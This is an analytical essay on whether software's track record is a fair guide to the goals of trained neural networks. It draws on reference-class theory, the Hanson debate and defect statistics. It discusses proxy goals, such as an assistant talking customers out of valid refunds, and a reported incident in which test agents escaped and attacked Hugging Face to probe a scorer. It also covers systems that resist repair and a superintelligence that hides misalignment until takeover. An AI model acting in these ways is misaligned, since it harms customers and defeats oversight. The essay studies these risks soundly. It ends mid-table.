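# Do trained neural networks belong in the same reference class as engineered software?

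## What it means to class an AI system with software

A reference class is a set of past cases whose observed frequencies people use to predict a new case. Software is a common choice of class for artificial intelligence (AI) systems because they run on computers, software companies build them, and software has a long record of error and repair. Most current AI systems, however, are trained neural networks. Their behaviour follows from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts to fit data. Forecasters have to decide whether such a network belongs in the same class as programs that people wrote line by line, and this is hardest when they are predicting what goals the system will pursue.

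Suppose a company builds an assistant to handle its customers' billing complaints. Its engineers write the code that trains the underlying model, and colleagues review and approve that code. The finished assistant passes all the company's tests, in which it grants valid refunds, refuses fraudulent ones and stays polite. This history would be reassuring for an ordinary program, and a manager who has released a hundred reviewed and tested programs has some idea how often one goes badly wrong. How well can the manager predict from the same history what the assistant will aim at next year, when it handles complaints unlike any in the tests?

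### Base rates and the choice of a class

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs within a reference class. If three of the manager's hundred earlier programs had a serious fault in their first year, the base rate is 3 percent. If a share *p* of the members of class F have property G, and we know only that a new case belongs to F, we infer that it has G with probability *p*. Choosing F is harder than calculating *p*, which only requires good records.

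The Cambridge logician John Venn, in *The logic of chance* (1866), gave an early account of the difficulty of choosing a reference class. On his view, probability deals with long series of cases that are irregular individually but regular in total. Inference about the members of a given series is straightforward, but in practice someone starts with a particular man, John Smith, and has to find the series he belongs to. Smith has an indefinite number of attributes, and each puts him in a class. In Venn's invented figures, 99 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, compared with 19 in 20 paupers of that age and one in three consumptives (people with tuberculosis). A consumptive pauper of thirty belongs to all three classes. These frequencies can all be true and still support conflicting forecasts about him, whereas true universal statements could not contradict one another.

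Choosing between two reference classes is only a mild problem when one contains the other. A class that is too wide includes cases that hardly resemble the one at hand, as when Venn imagines someone judging Smith's prospects from the mortality of animals in general. If the class is too narrow, it has too few cases, since few farmers from Suffolk share Smith's other attributes. Venn advised dropping attributes one by one until the class is large enough to give a steady average. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later turned much the same advice into a rule that one should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

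Choosing a reference class still takes judgement. Venn thought human mortality had an obvious class, "man", which everybody recognises. The risk that a house burns down has no such class. An insurer could count all buildings, only dwellings, or only dwellings with stoves. Insurers settled on rough grades of hazard and used the statistics they could get. Software is more like the houses. The manager could count all programs, only this company's programs, or only its billing programs, and each narrower class is closer to the case but has fewer members. The company may have trained only two assistants in this particular way, or none. Under Reichenbach's rule, the manager must then use a wider class, and the wide class with plentiful statistics is software, which probably explains much of the comparison's appeal.

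The narrowest-class rule doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Venn's example is Smith, a consumptive Englishman who wonders whether to move to Madeira. Suppose living there harms nine in ten Englishmen and helps nine in ten consumptives. Smith belongs to both classes, and the figures don't settle whether Madeira would help or harm him. For example, suppose the island harmed 900 of 1,000 English visitors and helped 900 of 1,000 consumptive visitors, with 20 people in both groups. It could have harmed all 20 or helped all 20, because each group has 100 exceptions, enough to include all of them.

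The obvious remedy is to count consumptive Englishmen separately, but that requires data on them. Without it, Venn said, people would in practice use the figures for consumptives, reasoning that a man's lungs have more to do with his health than his birthplace does. He added that this choice relies on something from outside the statistics, a judgement about causes.

Like Smith, the billing assistant belongs to more than one reference class. It comes from a software company that reviewed and tested it much as it does its other products. It is also the result of an optimization process, which places it in other classes whose histories have nothing to do with programmers. Most software is not learned, and many things shaped by learning or selection are not software, so neither class contains the other. Choosing between them requires an argument about which attribute has more to do with the outcome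 in question, because counting cases cannot settle which class to use.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem arises not only when probabilities are understood as frequencies but also under rival interpretations, including the view that they are degrees of belief. A forecaster who is 3 percent confident that the assistant will go wrong still needs a reason for choosing 3 rather than 30, and that reason will depend on which facts about the assistant the forecaster considers. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) draws on Hájek to argue that switching interpretations does not solve the problem of the single case, and that the main task is to find out which objective considerations should constrain a person's confidence.

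*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for people who make many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. A hosting company that predicts outages across ten thousand programs is well placed to use such tools. A forecast about the aims of one new model is much closer to the individual case, and will remain so until researchers have established the aims of many comparable models.

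### How people write a program

Engineered software is a program whose behaviour follows from instructions that people wrote to meet a stated purpose. The work starts with a specification, written before testing, of what the system must and must not do. The specification for the company's older billing program might include a rule that adds a 2 percent fee to any bill still unpaid after thirty days. A programmer turns this rule into code that compares the age of the bill with thirty and, if the age is greater, multiplies the amount by 1.02. A second programmer then reads the code before it goes into use, which is called code review.

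Testing means running the program on inputs for which the specification already fixes the right output: here a bill of 29 days, one of 30 and one of 31. Suppose the programmer wrote "thirty or more" where the specification required "more than thirty". The 30-day bill gets a fee it should not get, and the test fails. This is a code fault, a mistake in written code. The programmer finds the comparison, corrects it, and keeps the test so that the same mistake cannot slip back in later. (Real teams do all this in a less orderly way, and many write the tests before the code.)

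People make decisions at every stage of building software, and those decisions remain visible afterwards. The fee exists because someone asked for it, and 1.02 is in the code because someone typed it. Large programs do surprise the people who wrote them, since parts that work well alone can interact badly. But engineers can usually trace the surprise to particular instructions and check whether those instructions do what the specification required.

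### How people train a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Engineers choose its architecture, which is how many layers it has, how they connect and how many weights they contain. The weights start as random numbers, so the untrained network's output is noise.

The engineers also choose a loss, a formula that measures how far the network's output lies from the output they want. Write θ for all the weights together and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. With n training examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a wanted output yᵢ, the loss is an average over the examples:

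L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here ℓ is the penalty on a single example. The training code then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The symbol ∇L stands for that list of slopes, and η is the step size, which the engineers set. This procedure is called gradient descent. The code repeats the step a very large number of times, usually on a small batch of examples each time.

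The first long phase of training a language model, the kind of network behind the billing assistant, is pretraining. The examples are passages of text, and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. It is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Weights that reduce this penalty come to encode a fair amount of grammar and geography, though nobody writes down the rules or facts.

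A pretrained model continues text, which is some way from handling complaints. Developers often go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and something scores them. The score, called the reward, may come from human graders, from another model trained on human judgements, or from an automatic check. In the simplest version of the method, with R for the reward, each answer changes the weights like this:

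θ_new = θ_old + η · R · ∇ log p(answer)

A positive reward makes the answer more probable in future, and a negative one less probable. In the formula, R only scales a change to the weights during training. Once the company deploys the assistant with its weights fixed, there need be no reward at all. The formula does not guarantee that the finished network's behaviour will tend towards reward, or towards whatever the engineers hoped the reward was measuring.

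People choose the architecture, the data, the loss, the step size, the source of the reward and when to stop training. These choices and the code that carries them out make up the training pipeline. That code is engineered software, which people can specify, review and test in the ordinary way. But no engineer chooses the individual weights, and a reviewer who came across a weight of 0.013 could not tell whether it was a mistake. In the older program, the late fee is set in one line of code, whereas the assistant's tendency to be a little too generous with refunds may depend on thousands of weights that also do other things. This is why people who reject the comparison with software often say that developers grow these systems rather than build them.

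### What counts as a learned goal

A learned system's goal, as used here, is the outcome its behaviour tends towards across situations, including ones it was not trained on. The definition includes those situations because behaviour in training often fits more than one goal. Suppose graders reward the billing assistant whenever a customer ends the conversation content, and in the training conversations this happens when the assistant has solved the customer's problem. An assistant that aims to solve problems and one that aims to get customers to stop complaining will then behave alike, and both will score well. If a customer later arrives with a valid claim but little confidence in it, the first assistant will pay the refund and the second will talk the customer out of asking for it. The second has a proxy goal, which produces the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different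 behaviour elsewhere.

The definition requires neither consciousness nor an explicit representation of the outcome inside the network. It also allows for degrees. A thermostat tends towards a temperature, but only in one room and by one means. If a system can reach the same outcome by another means when the usual one is blocked, there is more reason to say it has a goal, and more practical need to know what that goal is.

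Some people doubt that trained networks have goals. *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI by the legal research institute LawAI, lists both "agent" and "pattern-matcher" as descriptions of how AI works, with "autocomplete on steroids" as a variant of the second. If a language model only produces text that fits its context, then different prompts will bring out different apparent aims, and no aim need persist across prompts. A related doubt is that a network may be a bundle of habits, each suited to some type of situation, that serve no common goal.

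These doubts may well be correct about some systems, and the behavioural definition allows for this. If the assistant's behaviour shows no common tendency across situations, it has no goal in this sense, and a forecaster should predict its habits one at a time. If it keeps closing complaints by whatever means are available, the effect on customers will be much the same whether or not it "really" has a goal.

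### The name, the mechanism and the forecast

Arguments about whether AI "is software" tend to run together a question about naming, a question about causes and a question about prediction.

The naming question is whether people should call a trained network software. LawAI lists "software" among the metaphors for AI, alongside "black box", "brain" and "alien". It holds that such a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose, but the choice still has consequences. Calling AI systems products suggests that product-safety law is enough, although that law may not cover risks that arise during development. In copyright suits over image generators, plaintiffs have described the models as collage tools that store compressed copies of artworks. Critics of that description prefer to compare a model to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a work,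 and under that comparison training may be lawful. A court therefore has good reason to care which comparison it adopts, but ruling that the billing assistant is software would not change how likely the assistant is to talk customers out of their refunds.

The question about causes is whether the network's behaviour comes about in the way a program's does. When the assistant answers a customer, the computer only executes instructions that people wrote: load the weights, multiply, add, pass the result to the next layer, choose a token. Yet these instructions stay the same whatever the weights are, and with other weights the same code might run a chess commentator. To explain why the assistant is generous with refunds, an engineer would have to look at the weights and the training behind them. Ordinary programs also read numbers from files, such as tax rates, and behave differently when the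 numbers change, but a person entered each tax rate for a reason and can check it against the statute.

The prediction question is whether the frequencies observed in software are a good guide to what the network will do. It is the only one of the three questions that involves choosing a reference class, and answering the other two doesn't settle it. Failure rates can differ widely between two things that share a name and a mechanism, and can be similar even when the mechanisms differ. An insurer, for example, can price the risk of fire without knowing whether a candle or a lightning strike will start it. Facts about causes are still evidence, as with Smith's lungs, because they give a reason to expect that a frequency will or won't carry over.

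The answer can also depend on which property someone wants to predict. The assistant may crash because a server has run out of memory or an update has broken its connection to the billing database. These are failures in the code around the model, which is engineered software, so the company's record with its other services is a sensible guide to how likely they are.

The two systems give wrong answers in different ways. If the older program has the wrong refund limit in its code, it will apply that limit to every customer until someone corrects it. The assistant may state the limit correctly to nine customers and get it wrong when the tenth phrases the question oddly. General statistics on code faults are little help in predicting how often this will happen. The company can get a better estimate by measuring the assistant's error rate on a sample of questions, as long as future questions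 resemble the sample.

Software companies count crashes, wrong outputs, security holes and late deliveries. They generally don't count programs that came to tend towards an outcome nobody had written into them, because an ordinary program has no training process through which that could happen. Their records therefore provide no obvious base rate for unintended goals. Anyone who wants to derive one from those records must first assume that an unintended goal is a kind of code fault, or is close enough to one in how it arises and how people catch it. That assumption needs a separate argument, because no count of past code faults could establish it.

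## The view that AI shares software's record, and the two opposite forecasts drawn from it

People who class AI with software disagree about what to predict from software's record. Some expect AI to turn out well because software companies test their products, fix what goes wrong and mostly end up with programs their owners are happy to use. Others expect the first very powerful AI to have goals its makers did not intend, because complicated programs almost never work the first time. Both groups describe the history of software more or less correctly.

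### The hopeful forecast

The economist Robin Hanson is probably the best-known hopeful forecaster. His *AI risk, again* (2023) responded to people who thought companies had been reckless to release chatbots such as ChatGPT. He expected that at some point in the next few centuries, the world economy would go from doubling about every fifteen years to doubling perhaps every few months, over a transition of roughly a decade. He thought AI was the most likely cause. A decade seemed to him plenty of time for the standard testing of big computer systems to reveal alignment problems, which are mismatches between what an AI system aims at and what its owners want.

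Hanson's other remark about software appears in his summary of a scenario he rejects, which people in this debate call "foom". In it, a small AI project stumbles on one extremely potent innovation, and its system suddenly grows from insignificance to more power than the rest of the world combined. Hanson wrote that before this explosion the system might have been "like most all computer systems today, very well tested" for agreement with its owners' goals. He made the remark in passing and gave no figures, but it is his most direct claim about software's record, and critics criticized it directly.

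Hanson explained the economics behind his view a month later in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay in Quillette. He argues that large organisations supply most AI systems, and that they monitor and test them closely because testing is cheap and failures expose them to damages and embarrassment. Makers and customers roughly choose the values implicit in what the systems do. Everyday use keeps revealing those values, and makers also test the systems in unusual situations. Makers and customers would suffer most of the harm from wrong values, so both have a reason to keep checking for them. The worst failures would resemble a military coup, or managers stealing from a firm's owners. Where outsiders might suffer more than the organisation, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

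Hanson concedes that AI systems may act strangely in unusual situations, and deceptively when they can get away with it. He replies that people do this too, which is why we test people in unusual situations and watch them more closely when circumstances change fast. This argument is about employees and doesn't depend on anything about software. Hanson says in the essay that he treats AI systems as comparable to both labourers and machines, so software is only part of his reference class.

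His confidence about foom rests on other grounds. In a passage reproduced in a forum linkpost of the essay, he gives the scenario a probability of much less than one percent because it requires several unlikely events together. The advance has to be sudden, improve abilities broadly and stay secret within one project for a long time. The system has to become an agent, and its values have to change radically as it grows. Finally, owners who test and monitor a very profitable system have to miss the change. Software's record of testing is relevant to the last of these events but hardly to the others.

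Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a much wider reference class. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and describes it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They present this as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

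Narayanan and Kapoor's account of testing is less flattering to software than one might expect. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal by a group that forecasts much faster progress, quotes them on a tool the company Epic made to predict sepsis in hospital patients. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that testers cannot anticipate every condition of use, and that careful institutions therefore adopt complex models slowly. Similarly, they say self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that evaluating a model does not tell us whether products built on it are useful.

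So Hanson is optimistic because he trusts testing, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing to miss things and are optimistic because they think slow adoption will limit the damage. Their argument can hold even if software quality turns out to be very poor, but it fails if people adopt AI quickly.

AI Futures Project argues that they do, because the least cautious users set the pace. Its example is an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which it says was released untested. The chatbot declared itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours before the company briefly took it down. The company responded to this conspicuous fault the same day, which gives Hanson some support. But millions of people kept using the chatbot as before, so customers imposed little of the penalty that his argument relies on.

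*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, disputes the inference from gradual impacts to continuity with past technologies, and from continuity to AI being normal. A technology could spread slowly and still fail in a way that earlier ones did not. Normal technologies have also caused a good deal of harm. In a 2026 article on the idea that AI is normal, the journalist Derek Thompson counts an early period of "safety chaos" as normal for a technology, citing American meatpacking and coal mining. Regulation eventually made coal mines safer, but the harm that came first makes a forecast that AI will follow the same course only moderately hopeful.

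Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, put the product view more bluntly in a September 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk. He said AI systems are products from companies, and what matters is whether the companies have tested and vetted them properly. Kaplan treats unexpected behaviour in AI as the same kind of oversight as a toy maker's failure to realise that a child could swallow a part and choke. He objects to any suggestion that the systems have independent goals.

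Mounk asked Kaplan about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a supposedly closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kaplan blamed "a total failure of the test environment" and spoke of incompetence and negligence. He thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to switch off the models' safety controls for the test, but OpenAI had also launched about a thousand copies of one program without properly isolating them.

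He is surely right that the environment was engineered software and that it failed. But that failure explains only how the agents got out, not why they did. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Even without attributing humanlike intent to the agents, we can say that they tended towards an outcome, and toy makers' records of choking contain nothing like that.

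### The first-try argument

The gloomy forecast starts from the observation that complicated programs nearly always contain mistakes when first run. A very powerful AI will be at least as complicated, so it will also contain mistakes, some of which will affect its goals. If the system is powerful enough, its makers may have no chance to correct it. The first such system will therefore probably have wrong goals and keep them.

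Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, gave the last step its usual name in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that researchers can practise on weak systems but must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone. His main reasons for expecting failure concern how training works. People often add a separate argument from software defects because programmers find it familiar. In one forum discussion, a commenter suggested explaining the whole danger to computer scientists as a superintelligence with tricky bugs.

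Measurements support the observation about mistakes. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* (2004) puts the industry average at 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code. For Microsoft's applications, it gives 10 to 20 errors per thousand lines during in-house testing and about 0.5 in the released product. If the older billing program has 20,000 lines, the industry range implies that it was released with 20 to 500 errors.

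McConnell also collected detection rates for the usual checks. A detection rate is the share of the faults still present that a check finds.

| Check | Lowest | Typical | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal code review | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Formal code inspection | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Unit test (one small part at a time) | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Integration test (parts together) | 25% | 35% | 40% |
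| System test (the whole program) | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Trial release at more than 1,000 sites | 60% | 75% | 85% |

No single check before release comes close to finding everything, and teams therefore use several. If a program starts with N faults and the checks have detection rates d₁, d₂ and so on, the number left is

N × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

If a program has 1,000 faults, formal inspection at its typical rate leaves 400, unit tests then leave 280, integration tests 182 and system tests about 109. About 263 faults would remain at the lowest rates and about 41 at the highest. The formula assumes that each check catches the faults the others missed as often as it catches the rest. In practice, obscure faults tend to escape every check, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

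The first-try argument takes this a small step further. If each of the 109 remaining faults has a 1 percent chance of causing visible trouble on the first day, the chance that none will is 0.99¹⁰⁹, or about one in three.

These figures are old and somewhat unreliable. Many come from large American companies in the 1970s and 1980s, and teams differ over what counts as a line and what counts as a fault. A company can often predict the defect rate of its next product from its earlier ones, but industry-wide records are sparse. The exact densities are easy to dispute, but it would be much harder to dispute that large programs usually ship with faults.

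There are exceptions, which matter because the gloomy forecast is often stated as a universal claim. In 1997 the mathematician Daniel Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail, his program for delivering email. By 2005 more than a million mail servers were running it and nobody had claimed the money. Bernstein credited the years he had spent identifying programming habits that lead to errors and redesigning his tools to remove them. He acknowledged several bugs unrelated to security.

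In 2005 the researcher Georgi Guninski reported that qmail could mishandle numbers on machines with very large memory. Bernstein refused to pay, arguing that nobody gives a mail process that much memory. In 2020 the security company Qualys showed that common installations set no memory limit on one part of the program, and that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Bernstein's code was correct as long as people ran it with limited memory, but that assumption became less safe over the fifteen years.

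The software for the American space shuttle is another exception. Charles Fishman reported in *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) that the last three versions each had about 420,000 lines and one error. The strictest case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its code does what a formal specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. At first, it assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, and no proof of this kind can show that the specification describes what users want.

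So people can write programs that work almost exactly as intended from the first day, if they accept the expense. In each of these cases, they could state exactly what the program should do and examine every line of it. The gloomy forecaster can fairly reply that AI companies work nothing like this, but the forecast then depends more on how companies make AI and less on how common bugs are in software generally.

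### The exchange over Hanson

Much of the debate over software's record took place in March 2023 in the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter disputed Hanson's phrase "very well tested" by citing two famous security holes.

Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, a library of code that many websites use for encryption. One feature let a visitor's computer send a short message to check that the connection was still open, together with a number giving the message's length. The server sent the message back. The code did not check the number against the actual message, so a visitor could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever happened to be next in the server's memory, including passwords. The commenter noted that this went undiscovered for about two years, in a library that only one or two people were maintaining. (Netcraft,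 which surveys web servers, put the share of secure sites exposed to it at about 17 percent.)

Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, a library that programs use to log events. If logged text contained an instruction in a certain format, Log4j would look up the address in it and could fetch and run code from there. An attacker only had to get such text into the log, for example by typing it into a search box. The vulnerability lasted about seven years, through versions 2.0 to 2.14, and the commenter called it plain bad design. Criminals used it for ransomware attacks on several governments.

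The commenter concluded that if faults like these could remain in such widely used code for years, some misalignment might also stay hidden through a few versions of an AI system. Another critic in the thread denied that companies test most software thoroughly. This critic described chip design, medicine and aerospace as partial exceptions, but wrote that failures keep happening even there.

One reply from Hanson's side pointed out that almost every business tracks its revenue in great detail, so a firm losing large numbers of unhappy customers would soon know and look into the reasons. On this view, the number of bugs in a product matters little. Websites running OpenSSL kept selling books and taking payments throughout those two years, and engineers patched the fault once researchers had announced it.

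Participants in another discussion on the same forum made the defence more precise. One observed that large technology companies build extremely complex products by writing buggy software and fixing problems as they come up, and that they earn a great deal of money from it. Each product has a failure rate that its customers will tolerate. In an example with invented figures, an online word processor that failed to save documents one time in a thousand might get 1 percent of its potential market. It might get half the market if it failed one time in ten thousand, and nearly all of it at one in a hundred thousand. Developers only have to get the failure rate below the level customers will tolerate, and the resulting income pays for further repairs.

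The other side in that discussion pointed out that the thresholds for acceptable failure differ enormously. Google's and Microsoft's software is good enough because most of its failures do little harm. If even one in a hundred of their bugs had killed somebody, lawsuits would have bankrupted both companies years ago.

In the thread about Hanson, the critic made several objections to the idea that lost revenue alerts firms to bugs. Firms find it hard to trace a loss of income to its cause. Customers often cannot switch easily, have only a few comparable suppliers, and care about things besides bugs. Technology companies do catch faults in payment and registration pages, which they watch closely, but their monitoring elsewhere can be very patchy.

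Then the critic called the whole matter irrelevant. A misaligned superintelligence would hardly depress its owner's revenue by behaving badly before its attempt to take over had succeeded. This seems to me — and to anyone who has followed the argument so far — 

the most important point in the exchange, because it concerns what owners can observe. Revenue is a good alarm for faults that annoy customers. It is a poor one for a system that pleases them for as long as pleasing them serves some other outcome.

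*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* attacked Hanson's method more than his view of software. Suppose someone asks whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction. Nobody would consult past transitions in the world economy, which took years or longer, because the physics of the explosion makes them irrelevant. The post concludes that people analyse the causes first and only then decide which trends to extrapolate. Venn had said much the same about the consumptive Englishman. One commenter complained that the critics appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating rates. That complaint is also reasonable, since a causal story not backed by frequency data can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Another commenter said that disputes of this sort always sounded like "reference class tennis".

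### Two counts of the same programs

Both forecasts can fit the same past record because the forecasters count different things. The manager in the earlier example released a hundred programs, three of which had a serious fault in their first year. An engineer who searched the code would probably find mistakes in all hundred. The gloomy forecaster counts programs with defects and gets 100 percent. The hopeful forecaster counts owners who were satisfied after the usual repairs and gets 97 percent or better. Heartbleed adds one to the first count but doesn't lower the second for most of the affected websites.

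Does either count resemble "has the wrong goal"?

A defect is a departure from the specification, usually a local one. A program that charges a late fee a day early has a defect, but it still does billing. If "wrong goal" means only that the billing assistant's aims will differ in some respect from what the company intended, the defect count suggests that a wrong goal is almost certain. In that sense, a wrong goal is about as alarming as a bug in a program. The gloomy forecast depends on the stronger claim that the goal will be so far off that pursuing it does great harm, and defect densities don't measure what share of faults are that harmful.

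Most mistakes in code make a program worse at its task, causing it to crash or calculate the wrong fee. By contrast, the assistant that talks customers out of valid claims is competent. It interprets complaints correctly, words its replies well and gets conversations closed. Random mistakes seldom produce a system that skilfully pursues an outcome nobody asked for, so a high rate of mistakes is weak evidence that one will appear. If one does, the training process is the more likely cause, because it selects for skill.

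The satisfaction count fails for a different reason. It depends on what owners notice. A proxy goal may keep matching the intended one through much of ordinary use, as it did in training. The company sees closed complaints and contented customers, so it would report that it is satisfied. The hopeful forecaster therefore counts the assistant with the proxy goal as a success until the two goals lead to different behavior where people notice it. Hanson's answer is to test in unusual situations, and how much such tests can reveal about a learned goal is a separate question.

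The closest thing to a wrong goal in ordinary software is a wrong requirement, where programmers correctly build something that nobody should have asked for. Log4Shell was largely of this kind. The lookup feature did what its developers meant it to do, and they had not thought about strangers writing into the log. (Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, objects to security comparisons in general because such holes matter mainly when an adversary is searching for them.)

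The consultant Capers Jones published average fault counts for American software projects per function point, a unit of program size based on what the program does for its users. He gave 1.00 faults in requirements, of which teams removed 77 percent before release, and 1.75 faults in code, of which they removed 95 percent. That leaves 0.23 requirement faults and 0.09 code faults. Requirement faults are therefore more than twice as common as code faults at release, although there were fewer of them to begin with. This is presumably because testers compare the program with its specification, so a program that meets a mistaken specification passes. Jones drew on records of client projects that outsiders cannot check, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

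Wrong requirements are a better reference class for forecasting a trained network's goals than all software bugs together, and their record is less encouraging than the general record of testing. The comparison is still inexact, because a wrong requirement is written down and a reader may notice the mistake, whereas a trained network can acquire a proxy goal even when every document describing the intended goal is correct.

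### The chance to repair

The forecasts also differ over what happens after something goes wrong. Let q be the chance that a new system has a serious flaw when its owners start using it, and r the chance that they find and repair the flaw before it does lasting damage. The chance of lasting damage is then q(1 − r). If q is 0.9, that chance is 0.9 percent when r is 0.99 and 72 percent when r is 0.2. Two people who agree on how often software is flawed can therefore give estimates of lasting damage that differ by a factor of eighty.

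Owners can repair a flaw in time only if it shows up in something they watch, it does so before the damage is done, and they can still change the system. Heartbleed failed the first requirement for two years. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, failed the second. Arkoudas's *On AI Ethics and Regulation* recounts that in August 2012 the firm's software began rapidly buying and selling shares and lost $440 million in less than an hour. Regulators later found that a technician had left new code off one of eight servers, where a reused setting switched on a function the firm had retired years earlier. Staff could see almost at once that something was badly wrong, but they needed about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm did not survive as an independent company.

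Ordinary software almost always meets the third requirement. Engineers may be slow to patch a program or lack the money, but the program does nothing to stop them. A system that tends towards some outcome by whatever means are available might interfere with a repair that would get in the way of that outcome. Whether real systems will behave like this is a causal question that the history of patching cannot answer, because the programs in that history had no such tendency.

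Hanson expects owners to have many chances to correct failures because he thinks AI systems will improve gradually, many firms will compete, and each venture will be a small enough part of the world that others can respond if it fails. A commenter defending this view wrote that critics cannot use a system's superintelligence to explain why its owners missed its early growth, since the superintelligence only comes afterwards. An opponent answered in 2023 that owners could miss this growth even without superintelligence. Developers had no good measure of the dangerous qualities and no automatic way to halt a training run, and managers who saw only an improved model would probably carry on. The largest developers have since adopted written thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which partly answers the objection, but those thresholds do not measure a system's aims.

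The first-try argument assumes that experience with earlier systems will not carry over. This assumption is easy to miss because every release is in one sense a first try. The company may have repaired ten versions of its billing assistant before it releases the eleventh. If the eleventh is a little better at the same work, those repairs are good evidence about it. But if it can also issue payments, change its own instructions and act without supervision, a proxy goal and the intended goal may diverge for the first time, and the earlier repairs dealt only with faults that had already appeared.

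Software that works well in one setting can fail in another. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance code that had worked well on Ariane 4, but it picked up sideways speed faster, and one measurement became too large for the space the code allotted to it. The main computer and its backup were running the same code, so both shut down, and the rocket broke up about forty seconds into its first flight, in June 1996. Engineers fixed the fault, and Ariane 5 flew more than a hundred times afterward. Forecasters can cite this record for pessimism or optimism about AI, depending on whether they emphasize the first launch or the later ones. Hanson expects an early failure of powerful AI to do roughly as much damage as a failure does now, with people still there to build the next version, while Yudkowsky expects that nobody would be left to build it.

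## The view that trained networks are grown and fall outside the class

Hopeful and gloomy forecasters who rely on software's record both assume that AI belongs in that class. Other people reject the assumption. On their view, the manager in the billing example should not consult the company's hundred earlier programs at all when predicting what the assistant will aim at. The argument is short:

1. Software's record of faults, tests and repairs comes from programs whose behaviour people wrote.
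2. Nobody wrote the behaviour of a trained network.
3. So the record does not transfer to trained networks.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. If the company's engineers had written all hundred programs in its old office and trained the assistant in its new one, nobody would discard the record for that reason. The argument also has to assume that software has the frequencies it does because people wrote its behaviour. This is a judgement about causes, like the choice between Smith's lungs and his birthplace.

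### What people mean by "grown"

David Manheim, who works on AI policy, made the case for a general audience in *AI is not software* (2024). He compares trained models to other things that exist on computers without being software. People edit and store wedding photographs with software, but they blame the photographer for a bad one, and no programmer can improve it by rerunning the code. A video meeting can go badly even when the video program works perfectly. Similarly, software runs the training, but a complicated probability model grows out of it. Unlike ordinary software, the model has no list of requested features for developers to check it against, and when it misbehaves they usually train it further or reword its instructions.

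Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the same image in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a saying he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. He compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but cannot easily predict or explain the structure that results.

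*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes one such structure, which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two together give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. No engineer chose the method it actually used, and few would have thought of it.

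Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made "grown" a central idea of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its online supplement, *Grown, Not Crafted*, they accept that AIs are code running on computers, but contrast them with "traditional handcrafted software" and say that AIs violate many assumptions people make about inventions. Soares began with the same contrast when Mounk asked him what the word meant in an interview for Persuasion. Manheim uses the contrast to warn against borrowed intuitions, while Yudkowsky and Soares use it as a step towards forecasting that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, will most likely kill everyone.

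Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, draws the line in a slightly different place. Technology, on this account, is anything people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, so a dog counts and a wolf does not. Some technologies are built. Every part of a car is there for a reason, and an engineer with enough time could explain them all. Ruby puts AI with wheat and horses, which people shaped without being able to give any such explanation. (What the history of breeding suggests about learned goals is a separate matter.)

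"Nobody wrote it" can mean that no person chose the behaviour, or that no person can explain why each part is there. Both are true of most networks. Some ordinary programs fit only one description, and they help show whether software's track record depends on someone having chosen the behaviour or on someone being able to explain the parts.

### Kane's five beliefs

In 2025, Boyd Kane wrote for people whose sound knowledge of ordinary software misleads them about AI. He listed five beliefs that he considers true of ordinary software but false of AI.

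| Belief | Ordinary software | Trained network, on Kane's account |
|---|---|---|
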